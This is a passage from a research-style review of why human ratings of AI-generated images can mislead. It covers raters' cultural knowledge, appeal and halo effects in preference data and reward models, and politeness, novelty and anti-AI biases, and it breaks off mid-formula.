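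Outsiders to a region were more likely than insiders to accept stereotypes as representative of it. They accepted rural scenes with basic infrastructure as typical of Africa and Southeast Asia, and pasta in sauce or meat and potatoes as typical of Europe. Insiders more often accepted ordinary things with no obvious regional features, such as a plain bag or a car on a nondescript street. A respondent in Europe said that African houses "were not developed", and one in Southeast Asia looked for European places that were "classy or elegant". An outsider's approval may therefore show only that a picture matches their expectations.

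People also disagreed about whether the requested object was there at all. Some people in Southeast Asia said that certain pictures generated from the prompt "storefront in Southeast Asia" didn't show a storefront, while people elsewhere said they did. The same happened with cooking pots in Africa. Raters have to know what the words in a prompt refer to before they can judge whether a picture is faithful to it, even though this seems like the easiest standard to check because the prompt is on record.

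A region as large as Africa is a crude way to define an insider, and even people from one country can differ. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) had small groups from eight countries judge 312 Gemini-generated pictures of their own cultures. One picture, supposedly of a person in Switzerland, showed Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss raters gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and a German-speaking Swiss rater gave it 1. Only the German-speaking rater knew the neighbouring German culture well enough to recognise the mistake.

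*CulturalFrames* (2025) studied whether images meet cultural expectations, and its annotators sometimes flagged different problems in the same image. If one annotator reports a fault and another doesn't, the second may have judged it unimportant or not noticed it.

Satisfaction was not a good measure of quality even when raters knew the culture. Kiden and colleagues found that satisfaction was not strongly linked to ratings of the pictures' content and didn't correlate with whether raters saw stereotypes or demeaning elements. These correlations are rough, because there were only about three raters per country. The Irish group laughed at family pictures full of Guinness and felt fairly positive about them, but also described the pictures as an accumulation of small slights. Swiss raters found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but called none of them demeaning, because the country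 promotes the same idealised image to tourists. In discussion, pictures that clashed with people's own experience often did leave them less satisfied, but the errors they found didn't fully explain their reactions.

### Turning local knowledge into a checklist

Members of a community can tell outsiders how to spot errors they would otherwise miss. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* with 27 people, of whom ten were blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine were from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight were from neighbouring Kerala. Each group considered two objects from its own culture. The UK group considered a guide cane, which blind people hold diagonally in front of them to detect obstacles, and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.

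In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at real and AI-generated pictures of each object and said whether each picture could represent the object to the general public, and why. Then they listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned the five to ten core features that participants agreed on into yes-or-no criteria, and a picture passed only if it met all of them.

Blind participants relied on written descriptions of the pictures, so checking was split between two people. A sighted person could report that a cane in a picture had a curved handle without knowing why that mattered, and a cane user could explain that a curved handle belongs on a walking stick, a different aid that mostly sighted people use.

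The criteria often concerned whether the object would work. A mridangam, a South Indian drum, needs leather straps along its body for tuning and a black circle on the drumhead that affects its tone. A Chundan Vallam, a Keralan racing boat, needs standing oarsmen who steer and set the rhythm. Other criteria distinguished the object from better-known ones. One participant said of the Kasavu saree from Kerala, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

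The researchers then applied the rubrics to 50 new pictures of each object, generated by five models from 2023 to 2025.

| Object | Pictures that met every criterion |
|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% |
| Pallanguzhi, a board game from Tamil Nadu | 18% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% |
| Mridangam | 10% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% |

Every picture of the mridangam from DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion and Flux lacked the black circle. GPT Image-1 failed mostly because it added decorative patterns that real drums don't usually have. A viewer who had never seen the instrument might well like the patterns.

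These pass rates are strict, since a picture with nine of ten features correct fails. They also depend on whose judgements the rubric is based on. The workshop participants disagreed on 33% of the pictures. When the researchers applied the rubrics to the same pictures, the results matched the majority view more than 80% of the time, but this test favoured the rubrics because their criteria came from the participants' comments on those pictures. Small groups recruited through the researchers' own contacts can't represent all of Kerala or all blind people in Britain.

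Some criteria record a preference among factually accurate versions. Braille notetakers can have either a braille or a QWERTY keyboard, so a picture showing either one can be accurate. The blind participants preferred pictures with a braille keyboard because it shows the tactile side of their culture and supports their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. An outsider could confirm from a product catalogue that both kinds exist, but would have to ask blind people which is more appropriate to show.

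The rubric lets outsiders check many of the other criteria, which they could not do before. Anyone who knows that a drumhead should have a black circle can see whether it has one. Even an expert, however, may be unable to tell from a picture what a drumhead is made of. Still, a rating of "8 out of 10" from someone who has never seen a mridangam is more informative if that person also reports that the straps are missing.

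### Accurate images that users reject

People who know little about a subject may judge an image too generously, but they may also reject an accurate one because it doesn't look the way they expected. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, observed such rejections while testing an interface that shows users competing interpretations of a prompt. The system searches Wikipedia for disputed aspects of the subject, suggests pictures based on them and explains each suggestion with a source.

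The 29 participants each built a collage of ten pictures on a subject of their choice, using this interface and three others. One participant chose "An Arab person" and received a picture of a Sudanese Arab. The participant first responded that the collage ought to include this identity, but then left the picture out, explaining that it "just does not resonate with me" and that Sudanese Arabs were unfamiliar.

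Shaw and colleagues describe this as a wider pattern, in which participants accepted that a picture might be factual and rejected it anyway, but they give only this example and do not report how often it happened. A collage has only ten places, so leaving a picture out is a milder judgement than calling it bad. However, the reasons participants gave for adding pictures are consistent with this pattern. With the three other interfaces, the most common reason was familiarity, followed by realism. Familiarity meant that a picture fitted the participant's assumptions, whether or not the participant thought those assumptions were true to life.

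Another participant asked for "a Jewish person" and received pictures of Black people from a system that rewrote prompts to make the results more diverse. The participant at first found the pictures inappropriate, but on reflection became unsure, blamed a "lack of knowledge" and wondered what makes a person Jewish apart from religion. A rating given before that reflection would have recorded a confident objection.

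Users can also be right to reject an unexpected image. Other participants rejected racially diverse pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution and the signing of the US Declaration of Independence because they knew the pictures were historically wrong. The rating alone doesn't distinguish these cases from the Sudanese one, because in each the user rejected something unexpected. Only someone who knows the subject can tell which rejections were correct.

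### Ratings from people who cannot check

A high rating from someone who can't check an output can still show that the description was clear, arrived quickly, answered the question asked and didn't conflict with anything the person already knew. That may be most of what matters to a blind user who wants a rough idea of a room, but a high rating is weak evidence that a description gave the right dose or address.

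In the invented example of 1,000 images, approval of the same model fell from 84% to 69% once users became more watchful. Expert knowledge can lower approval in the same way, so a system may score better with people who know less about its subject.

This makes it risky to compare ratings between groups or subjects. A model might score higher on pictures of Kerala than on pictures of London because it draws Kerala better, or because most of the raters have been to London and notice mistakes in pictures of it. The Sudanese example shows that ratings can also be biased the other way, if raters reject accurate pictures of places they don't know. A company that corrects the errors users report will also hear about wrong seat numbers sooner than about invented blood vessels, even if the invented blood vessels are more common.

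Researchers can at least find out what raters know. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how well AI systems depict cultural objects, asked raters how familiar they were with each object and which details made a picture accurate or inaccurate. *Jury Duty* (2026), which used pictures from a recent Gemini model, selected its ten annotators by cultural affiliation, fluency in the language and spending at least ten hours a week on the country's social media. Such criteria don't guarantee expertise, as the Swiss raters showed, but they let researchers see whether scores fall as familiarity rises. Hall and colleagues recommend asking people both inside and outside a region, because a picture that only outsiders find typical is probably a stereotype.

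When users are asked for a rating also matters. Blind users caught errors by touch, by trying out answers and by asking friends, all of which take time. Someone who hears the wrong cooking time can rate the answer immediately but won't discover the error until dinner is underdone or burnt. A thumbs-up button beneath the answer records the first reaction. If users were also asked an hour later whether the answer was right, some of these errors could affect the rating.

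Users may also check less over time. One participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers after they repeatedly proved accurate. Checking less is sensible when a tool is reliable, but if the app then misread a label, she would be less likely to find out, and her rating could stay as high as before.

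## How visual appeal affects preference ratings

Someone who sees every error in an image may still prefer it to a more faithful one because it looks better. This is a particular problem for preference ratings, in which people choose the output they like best from two or more, because the ratings record the choice but not the reason. Researchers and companies collect hundreds of thousands of these ratings, usually from people who can see the prompt and could check the outputs against it.

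### How researchers collect preferences

In most studies, annotators see several images that one or more models generated from the same prompt, and they pick a favourite, rank the images or score each one. Xu and colleagues selected 10,000 prompts written by real users, each with four to nine images, and had annotators drag the images into five slots from best to worst. A ranking of k images without ties gives k(k − 1)/2 paired comparisons, so five images give ten. The valid rankings covered 8,878 prompts and produced 136,892 comparisons. Xu and colleagues used these to train ImageReward, a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict what people will approve. Developers use its scores to select images and to train image generators.

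*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares several sets of annotator instructions. For Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset, people see two images and click the one they "personally prefer". For HPD, another widely used dataset, people rank four images by considering their own taste, the match to the text and the image quality together. Some recent studies still combine criteria. In *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), for example, annotators gave three images a single ranking based on prompt alignment, aesthetic quality and composition. For *HPSv3++* (2026), however, annotators chose the best and worst of six images twice, once for how well they followed the text and once for how good they looked.

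Public leaderboards collect the least detail about voters' preferences. Arena counts a vote for the prettier image the same as a vote for the more faithful one.

### What one overall score contains

Before ranking the images, the ImageReward annotators scored each one from 1 to 7 in three ways. The overall score was for how good the image was and how happy they would be to receive it from an AI assistant. They also scored how well the image matched the text, with 7 for an image that showed every object described, with the right properties. The third score was for "fidelity", which in these studies means freedom from visual errors, such as a second horn on a unicorn. A well-drawn horse has high fidelity even if the prompt was for a unicorn.

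The fidelity question also measured appeal to some extent. To earn a 7, a picture had to be "beautiful and coordinated" as well as free of errors. A car with a tyre visibly separated from its body could still get a 4 if the picture as a whole was coherent. The overall score therefore included appeal at least twice, through the annotator's happiness and the fidelity rating.

When annotators combine alignment and quality into one score, nobody can recover the separate judgments. *COMFYCLAW* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5 on which a 3 meant an acceptable image with visible problems in either alignment or quality. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), an image could have minor omissions and still score 4, or "Good". An annotator who considered the missing raven minor could have given that picture a 4 while following the instructions.

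The result depends on how much weight each part gets. Suppose, as a simplification, that

overall score = w × match + (1 − w) × appeal

where w is the weight the annotator gives to the prompt. Take an image that is Δa points more appealing than its rival and Δm points less faithful. It wins whenever w is below Δa/(Δa + Δm). If it leads by three points on appeal and trails by two on match, it wins unless match counts for more than 60% of the score.

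Annotators don't always decide for themselves how much visual appeal should count. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) hired people to compare images from a model they had trained with images from other models. They told evaluators in written guidelines that, for most tasks, fidelity and aesthetic quality are more important than match to the text. They allowed an exception if one image clearly matched the text better, was only slightly worse in fidelity and had no defects likely to cause psychological discomfort.

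One worked example in the guidelines used the prompt "Colorful art fire". Two of the four images showed a fire, and the more colourful of the two was less attractive. The guidelines ranked the more attractive one first because it matched the text "well enough", although the prompt had asked for colour.

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues based their guidelines on those for ImageReward, in which Xu and colleagues had ranked fidelity and harmlessness above match to the text. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which reviews how researchers built such datasets, describes another in which image quality takes precedence. A rule like this is practical because annotators who share it should agree more often, and because a deformed face may disturb people more than a missing lantern. But it affects what the results mean. Evaluators preferred the new model's images to the original Stable Diffusion model's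 80.3% of the time, and they had learned from the guidelines to put appearance ahead of match to the prompt in most cases.

### Separate questions, different winners

When researchers ask about appeal and faithfulness separately, the answers can differ. Vasconcelos, Rashwan and colleagues (2024), in *Greedy Growing Enables High-Resolution Pixel-Based Diffusion Models*, compared their model, Vermeer, with SDXL, an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. For each of 495 prompts, 13 people said which model's image looked better and 13 said which fitted the prompt better. They could also answer "unsure" if the two images were equally good or equally bad.

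Vermeer won 61.4% of the comparisons with SDXL on aesthetics, but the two models were only 1.7 percentage points apart on how well the images matched the prompt. Vasconcelos and colleagues pooled the answers and reported that people preferred Vermeer 44.0% of the time and SDXL 21.4%.

That lead came almost entirely from appearance. Both questions had the same number of answers, so the pooled figures imply that Vermeer won about 27% of the comparisons on how well the image matched the prompt and SDXL won about 25%, with nearly half of the answers "unsure". An automatic test of whether the images contained what the prompts described also gave the models almost equal scores, 81.2 for Vermeer and 81.5 for SDXL. Someone who needed an image to follow a complicated prompt would have had little reason to switch models.

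Annotators also agreed with each other more about match than about aesthetics. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 for match and 0.27 for aesthetics.

*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) tested StruPO, a system that rewrites a user's prompt before an image model draws it, against several alternatives. On one set of prompts, StruPO beat a rival called VisualPrompter on aesthetics, with 71% wins and 15% losses, but narrowly lost on consistency with the prompt, with 31% wins and 36% losses. Pooling these answers as in the Vermeer study would give StruPO another two-to-one victory, even though its images matched the prompt less often. StruPO won its other 17 comparisons, so the more attractive images were usually the more faithful ones too.

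ReNO shows a milder version of the same split between aesthetics and faithfulness. The method adjusts the random noise an image is generated from until reward models score the image higher. In a user study, people compared images made with and without ReNO, and ReNO's images with those of other models. They answered separate questions about faithfulness, aesthetics and personal preference. ReNO's advantage was larger on aesthetics than on faithfulness against every model, although the developers' automatic tests had mostly measured how well it followed prompts.

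### What predicts overall preference

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images on six qualities and overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with aesthetics, style, lack of artifacts, correct anatomy and correct composition. Only object adherence, which is whether the image contains the requested objects, lacked a strong correlation with the overall rating.

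Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may be relatively unimportant to people's preferences, but its correlation with the overall rating also depends on how much the images differed in adherence. The pairs came from 14 of the best open models of the time. If both images usually contained the requested objects, object adherence couldn't have decided many comparisons, however much people cared about it. Correct composition, which includes whether objects are where the prompt placed them, is also part of prompt faithfulness and correlated strongly with the overall rating, so the study doesn't show that people ignore the prompt.

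When the researchers converted the special
ists' overall judgements into Elo scores for the models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those on ImgSys, a public voting site. The factors that influence the specialists' overall ratings may therefore also influence leaderboard positions.

A much larger dataset, from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), allows an indirect comparison. It contains people's judgements on 918,315 pairs of images, covering aesthetics, detail, match to the text and overall quality. The researchers tested how often automatic scores picked the image that people had preferred, which guessing would do about half the time. These scores included the CLIP score, which measures how well an image and a text match, and one that predicts how attractive people will find an image.

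| Automatic score | Overall preference | Aesthetics | Match to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 64% | 68% | 83% |
| Aesthetic score | 63% | 83% | 69% |

Each score predicted the quality it was built for well, and the two predicted overall preference about equally well. In two other datasets, the aesthetic score did slightly better, with 57% against 54% on ImageReward and 73% against 71% on the second version of HPD. People's overall preferences therefore seem to depend on both qualities, and neither clearly matters more.

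The 69% in the last column is harder to explain. According to *Bias at the End of the Score*, the aesthetic score ignores the prompt, yet it often predicted which image people would judge to be the better match. One possible reason is that better models produce images that are both prettier and more faithful, and about 80% of the pairs compared images from different models. Another is that people judge a prettier image to be more faithful than it is.

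The newest datasets separate the questions more strictly, which makes such correlations harder to calculate. *HPSv3++* has ratings for aesthetics and text-following but no overall preference ratings to compare them with. For *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, five professional designers judged aesthetics and five others judged fidelity to the description. Each criterion also had its own set of 80 prompts, so the ratings can't show whether a design that did well on one criterion also did well on another.

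### Accepting an error or failing to see it

Someone might prefer an attractive image that leaves something out for two main reasons. They may know that the raven is missing and decide that the lighting makes up for it. Or the picture's beauty may lead them to believe that it matches the prompt better than it does. Psychologists call this error a halo effect. A well-known example is the tendency to assume that physically attractive people are also happier and more successful.

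An overall score can't distinguish the two. Suppose that appeal inflates the perceived match, so that a person perceives the match as

match + h × appeal

where h is the strength of the halo. Putting this into the earlier formula gives

overall score = w × match + (1 − w + wh) × appeal

For a person who gives the prompt a weight of w = 0.5 and has a halo effect of h = 0.25, appeal has 1.25 times as much influence as match. A person with no halo effect who gives the prompt a weight of about 0.44 would produce the same ratio. The two would rank every set of images identically, even though the first is mistaken about the image and the second only cares a little less about the prompt.

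An experiment could distinguish a halo effect, in which appeal makes a picture seem more faithful to its prompt, from a deliberate trade of faithfulness for appeal. For the prompt "a woman with a raven on her head", researchers would make four pictures, an attractive one and a plain one with the raven and an attractive one and a plain one without it. People in one group would each see a single picture and rate only how well it matched the prompt. If the attractive picture scored higher than the plain one with the same contents, that would be a halo effect. A second group would choose between the attractive picture without the raven and the plain one with it, and say whether each picture had a raven. Those who knew the raven was missing and still chose the attractive picture would be making a trade. The experiment would need many prompts, because one raven picture couldn't show how people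 respond to subtle omissions.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment for prompt faithfulness. The closest test of a halo effect is by Mannering and colleagues, who studied image quality. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated every face, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. The participants then rated how attractive each face was.

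The analysis used only the real photographs, which the researchers assumed were about equal in quality. Participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when asked about quality, though the tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, and having just put a face first may have led some of them to rate it as more attractive. A sharper or better-lit photograph could also make a face look more attractive, in which case ranking it higher for quality would be partly correct.

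Mannering and colleagues also used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard in which the less attractive real photographs competed against the more attractive AI-generated faces. The AI-generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning roughly 67 comparisons in 100. That lead exceeds the 79 points Microsoft AI reported between two versions of its image model. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points. Faces are probably an extreme case, and a leaderboard that also includes logos and landscapes would show a smaller effect.

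The Vermeer study offers some evidence against a large halo effect on prompt faithfulness. Vasconcelos and colleagues made the model's images more attractive by adding words to the prompts and training it further on 3,000 good-looking pictures. People's aesthetic preference for Vermeer increased, but their judgements of how well its images matched the prompts changed little. The score on an automatic test of match also barely changed, from 80.8 to 81.2. If beauty strongly inflated perceived faithfulness, the judgements of match should have risen along with the aesthetic ones. But these people compared two images side by side and were told to judge one thing at a time, so someone glancing at a single picture may be easier to mislead.

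Xu and colleagues suspected that very poor image quality could affect whether people thought an object matched the text. This could be a halo effect in reverse, or it could be a fair judgement, since a badly drawn cat may not be recognisable as a cat. In the same data, images from prompts with a larger share of phrases meant to improve how an image looks, such as "8k" and "highly detailed", generally scored higher on both match to the text and fidelity. However, prompts that consist largely of these phrases also ask for fewer specific objects, so they are easier to satisfy.

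If people knowingly trade faithfulness for visual appeal, asking them separately how well the image matches the prompt will reveal the missing raven. If a halo effect is biasing their judgment, they will overrate the match too, and someone will have to check the contents item by item.

### When appeal is what the user wants

Preferring the prettier image is often reasonable. Someone who types "forest, fog, two deer" to make a phone wallpaper may be delighted with a more attractive scene that has only one deer, because the prompt was just a rough guide. A high rating then correctly records that they got what they wanted.

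*POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for this kind of creative work. The tool looks for features that a model repeats across its images and alters the prompt to vary them. For "an ancient artist is composing a piece of work", a model might keep drawing a bearded old man, and the tool could ask for a young Egyptian woman instead. Han and colleagues acknowledge that changing prompts automatically is in tension with prompt fidelity, but the 28 participants needed fewer prompts to get a result that satisfied them when they used the tool. Most of the tool's changes filled in details the prompt had left open, so the study supports interpreting prompts more loosely more than it supports ignoring what they ask for.

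People also often prefer the more faithful image. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) presents pairs from a public dataset in which both images are high quality and annotators chose the one that followed the prompt more closely. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often annotators choose this way. But they fit the idea that faithfulness to the prompt influences the choice more when both images look good.

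When a prompt asks for something unattractive, a general preference for attractive images can lead to higher scores for images that follow the prompt less closely. Mannering and colleagues gave three image models the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the images' scores on a reward model trained on HPD. With one of the image models, PixArt-α, the average preference score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while the faces' attractiveness, as estimated by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

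Annotators usually judge prompts written by strangers, so they can't always tell which kind of request they are looking at. Xu and colleagues told their annotators to use their best judgement to infer what the user had intended. A prompt for "a red bicycle, side view" could come from someone decorating a café or someone illustrating a repair manual. An annotator who picks the prettier image doesn't know whether it matters that the bicycle has no chain.

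## How politeness and study design raise ratings

An annotator who notices that a bicycle in a generated image is missing its chain can still rate the image 6 out of 7. When people give ratings, they consider who is asking and how their answer will make them look. Several biases can raise their ratings.

Demand characteristics are cues in a study that tell participants what the researcher hopes to find. *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to psychologist Martin Orne and notes that participants often want an experiment to succeed. According to Villanova University's *Expectations, motivations and task demands*, such cues can encourage the hoped-for response even from people "inclined toward some other option". A participant who knows that the researcher built the image model also knows which score would please her, even if the raven is plainly missing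 from the image.

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some users will click "agree" on "the image matches my request" without comparing the image with their request. The raven survey's scale, from strongly dissatisfied to strongly satisfied, is less prone to this bias because it contains no statement to agree with.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* that it can suppress negative feedback. For example, a participant who asked for a raven and didn't get one may prefer not to mention it if they suspect their own clumsy prompt was the cause.

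Novelty can also raise ratings, and the higher ratings are often sincere. Someone who has never used an image generator may be so pleased to get a picture at all that they hardly mind if it leaves out a bird they asked for. In studies of other technologies, engagement often peaks in the first encounters and then declines.

### Two phones in Bangalore

Dell and colleagues measured how much people's judgement of a product changes when the person asking seems to have made it. In 2011 they interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, including 250 auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute. Each man watched a 21-second music clip on two identical smartphones and said which looked better, or whether they looked the same. In most interviews, the interviewer said that one phone used "my new player". She also asked for an honest opinion.

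In the first experiment the two clips were identical too. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Those who had a preference were therefore about 2.5 times as likely to choose hers. The ratio varied with who was asking whom:

| Participants | Interviewer | Chose hers | Chose the other | Same | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
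| Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |

The ratio of 5 comes from only 42 drivers. The difference between the two interviewers could be due to chance in this experiment, and it only just reached statistical significance in the second. The local interviewer also translated for the foreign one, so the foreigner's interviewees faced two people instead of one. Dell and colleagues can't tell whether the foreigner's social status or the presence of a second person caused the difference.

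In the second experiment, the researchers made one clip visibly worse by cutting it from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving the frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither phone, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the degraded clip and 38 preferred the sharp one. When the local interviewer claimed the degraded clip, 18 of 50 preferred it. When the foreign interviewer claimed it, 27 preferred it and 19 preferred the sharp one. Among students, the number who preferred the degraded clip rose from 1 to 10 out of 50.

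Most drivers could evidently see the fault, since they picked the sharp clip when nobody had a stake in the answer. The others may have answered out of politeness, but Dell and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to believe what they said. One student, for example, watched two identical clips and praised the interviewer's clip for its better frame rate. However, participants made these comments to the same interviewer, so a polite person would have had a reason to make them convincing. One man added, "please don't be cross with me if it wasn't the right one".

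Each explanation may be true of different people. *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* sets out a framework in which cues in a study can shape people's experience as well as their answers. A participant affected in this way no longer sees the fault, so a promise of anonymity wouldn't lead them to report it.

No known study has adapted the Bangalore experiment to generated images, though it would be easy to do. An interviewer would show participants two pictures and say "my model made this one" about the worse one.

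### Surveys without an interviewer

People usually rate generated images alone at a screen, which should weaken the wish to please researchers but may not remove it. Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson argue that automated studies are affected too. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), they led participants to believe that the keyboard they were testing was based on research, which improved both their typing performance and the experience they reported. The second experiment was a thought experiment about feeling that a body in virtual reality is one's own. The design revealed the hypothesis, and participants gave answers that fitted it even when they hadn't experienced the illusion. People could likewise report satisfaction in a survey without feeling it.

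*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), however, cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis didn't change the experimental effects. It also cites a framework in which participants bias results only if they know the hypothesis, want to comply and have a strategy for doing so. People rating an image can easily meet two of these conditions, because they can guess that the developer wants a high score and they know how to give one. It is less clear whether anonymous participants care enough to do so.

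Mummolo and Peterson's result is also less reassuring about averages than about comparisons, because an experimental effect is a difference between groups. If courtesy adds half a point to every rating, the difference between two image models stays the same, but both look better than they are. A company that advertises an average of 4.5 out of 5 would benefit from this kind of bias.

### What "new" and "AI" do to a rating

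The Bangalore interviewer called the player "my new player", so some participants may have responded to "new" rather than "my". Ma and colleagues tested the effect of "new" separately by having 48 people use pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied the order and which version got which label, so the colours couldn't explain the results.

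Up to 77% of participants, depending on the technology, preferred the version labelled "new". They rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher than the "old" one. With the chatbots, they rated whichever version they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other. They also missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse, which suggests that the label changed their performance as well as their opinions. The label affected people's judgements whether they were keen on new technology or wary of it.

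The label "AI" had a weaker effect in another experiment, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026). The researchers gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse and told them in two of three rounds that AI was assisting it. In one of these two rounds, they also attached a fake sensor that supposedly read the student's heart rate. The students expected to do better with AI, but afterwards they didn't rate the mouse as more usable, and they performed about the same. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. People clicking on targets also find out at once whether the mouse is helping, which is feedback they wouldn't get from looking at a picture.

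Expectations can also lower satisfaction with generative AI. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) let 365 people choose between a powerful language model and a smaller one presented as energy-efficient. Those who chose the "eco-friendly" model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, which Klesel and Messer attribute to a placebo effect. But participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

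These experiments tested text and computer equipment. Whether calling an image generator "new" makes people overlook a missing object remains untested.

### Rating an image one has made

A user who typed the prompt may also feel that the picture is partly their own work. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024) reports a direct test of this, using an online contest in which people made pictures with DALL-E 3. Ninety-five of the entrants each scored their own entry from 0 ("very bad") to 10 ("very good"), and about 13 other people scored each of these entries.

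Creators rated their own pictures 2.0 points higher than people who hadn't entered the contest did, and 1.7 points higher than other entrants did. When these other entrants rated several pictures, they scored their own about 1.6 points higher than the rest.

Pride is only one possible reason why creators rated their own pictures higher than other people did. The creators of the ten best pictures each won $25, so participants had a motive to inflate their own scores, although they didn't mark their rivals down. They could also generate as many pictures as they liked and submit their favourite. People will naturally like a picture they chose by their own taste more than a stranger does, even if they rate it without bias. Participants rated how good the pictures were, so the results don't show whether creators also overrate how well their pictures match the prompt.

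Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, found that people felt more ownership of an AI-written story when they had written longer prompts for it. If the same holds for images, it could make satisfaction ratings a less reliable measure of faithfulness, because a long prompt also gives the model more details to leave out. However, the person who wrote the prompt is more likely than a stranger to notice an omission.

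### When people mark AI down

Many people dislike AI-generated art and may rate it too low. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of experiments on how people respond to art when they know that AI was involved. This knowledge had a small negative effect on emotional responses such as liking (27 studies) and a moderate one on judgements of meaning (26 studies). Dolan's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (2026), a news report on the analysis, adds that the bias was stronger among older people and in online experiments. De Rooij cautioned in the report that many studies had presented AI as an independent artist, which may have provoked harsher reactions than ordinary use would.

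The format of the question affects whether people show a preference for human art over AI art. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), 250 people used a rating scale and 102 chose between two works. The results conflicted, with the preference for human art appearing in the choices. A rating scale may therefore miss a bias that would determine which work people choose.

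Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) tested how labels affect judgements of literary style. Human readers showed a 13.7-percentage-point preference for text labelled as human-written, and AI models showed a 34.3-point preference. The same feature of a text could be judged a strength or a weakness, depending on the label.

A participant who has heard that AI pictures contain mistakes might lower their rating to show that they looked carefully. None of these experiments isolates that motive, but Dell and colleagues note that some participants resent the experimenter and try to disprove the hypothesis, and that outsiders doing research in rural Kenya may meet with suspicion instead of deference.

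If some users are courteous and others hostile, the average rating could be right even though the ratings have become a worse guide to which images are faulty. Suppose users answering frankly would approve 90% of faithful images and 30% of faulty ones. Courtesy can raise the first figure by at most 10 points but the second by up to 70, so it narrows the 60-point gap that makes ratings informative. Dislike that takes 20 points off both figures leaves the gap unchanged, so it doesn't reverse that narrowing.

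### What better study design can fix

A neutral interviewer can work well. In Bangalore, few drivers preferred the degraded clip when the interviewer claimed neither phone. For generated images, someone with no stake in the model can ask the questions, or participants can answer on an anonymous form, which should also reduce social desirability bias. Dell and colleagues also recommend asking for facts rather than opinions. Another safeguard, described in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, is to ask participants at the end what they think the study was about and see who guessed.

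Blind labels hide the maker and version of each image, which prevents words like "new", "ours" and "AI" from affecting ratings, but people can still guess. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was made by a human or by AI, and then chose a favourite. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. They may have liked a picture more because they thought a person had made it, or they may have taken their liking as a sign of a human artist. If the first explanation is right, dislike of AI can affect even a blind rating. Hiding labels also doesn't remove the effect of image generators being new to people, so researchers have to ask the same people again after weeks of use.

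Balanced wording reduces acquiescence bias and allows an estimate of its size. Researchers randomly split participants into two groups and ask one whether "the image contains everything in the prompt" and the other whether "the image leaves out something in the prompt". Let p be the share who would frankly say that nothing is missing, and c the share who agree with anything. Then

agreement with the first statement = c + (1 − c) × p

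agreement with the second statement = c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

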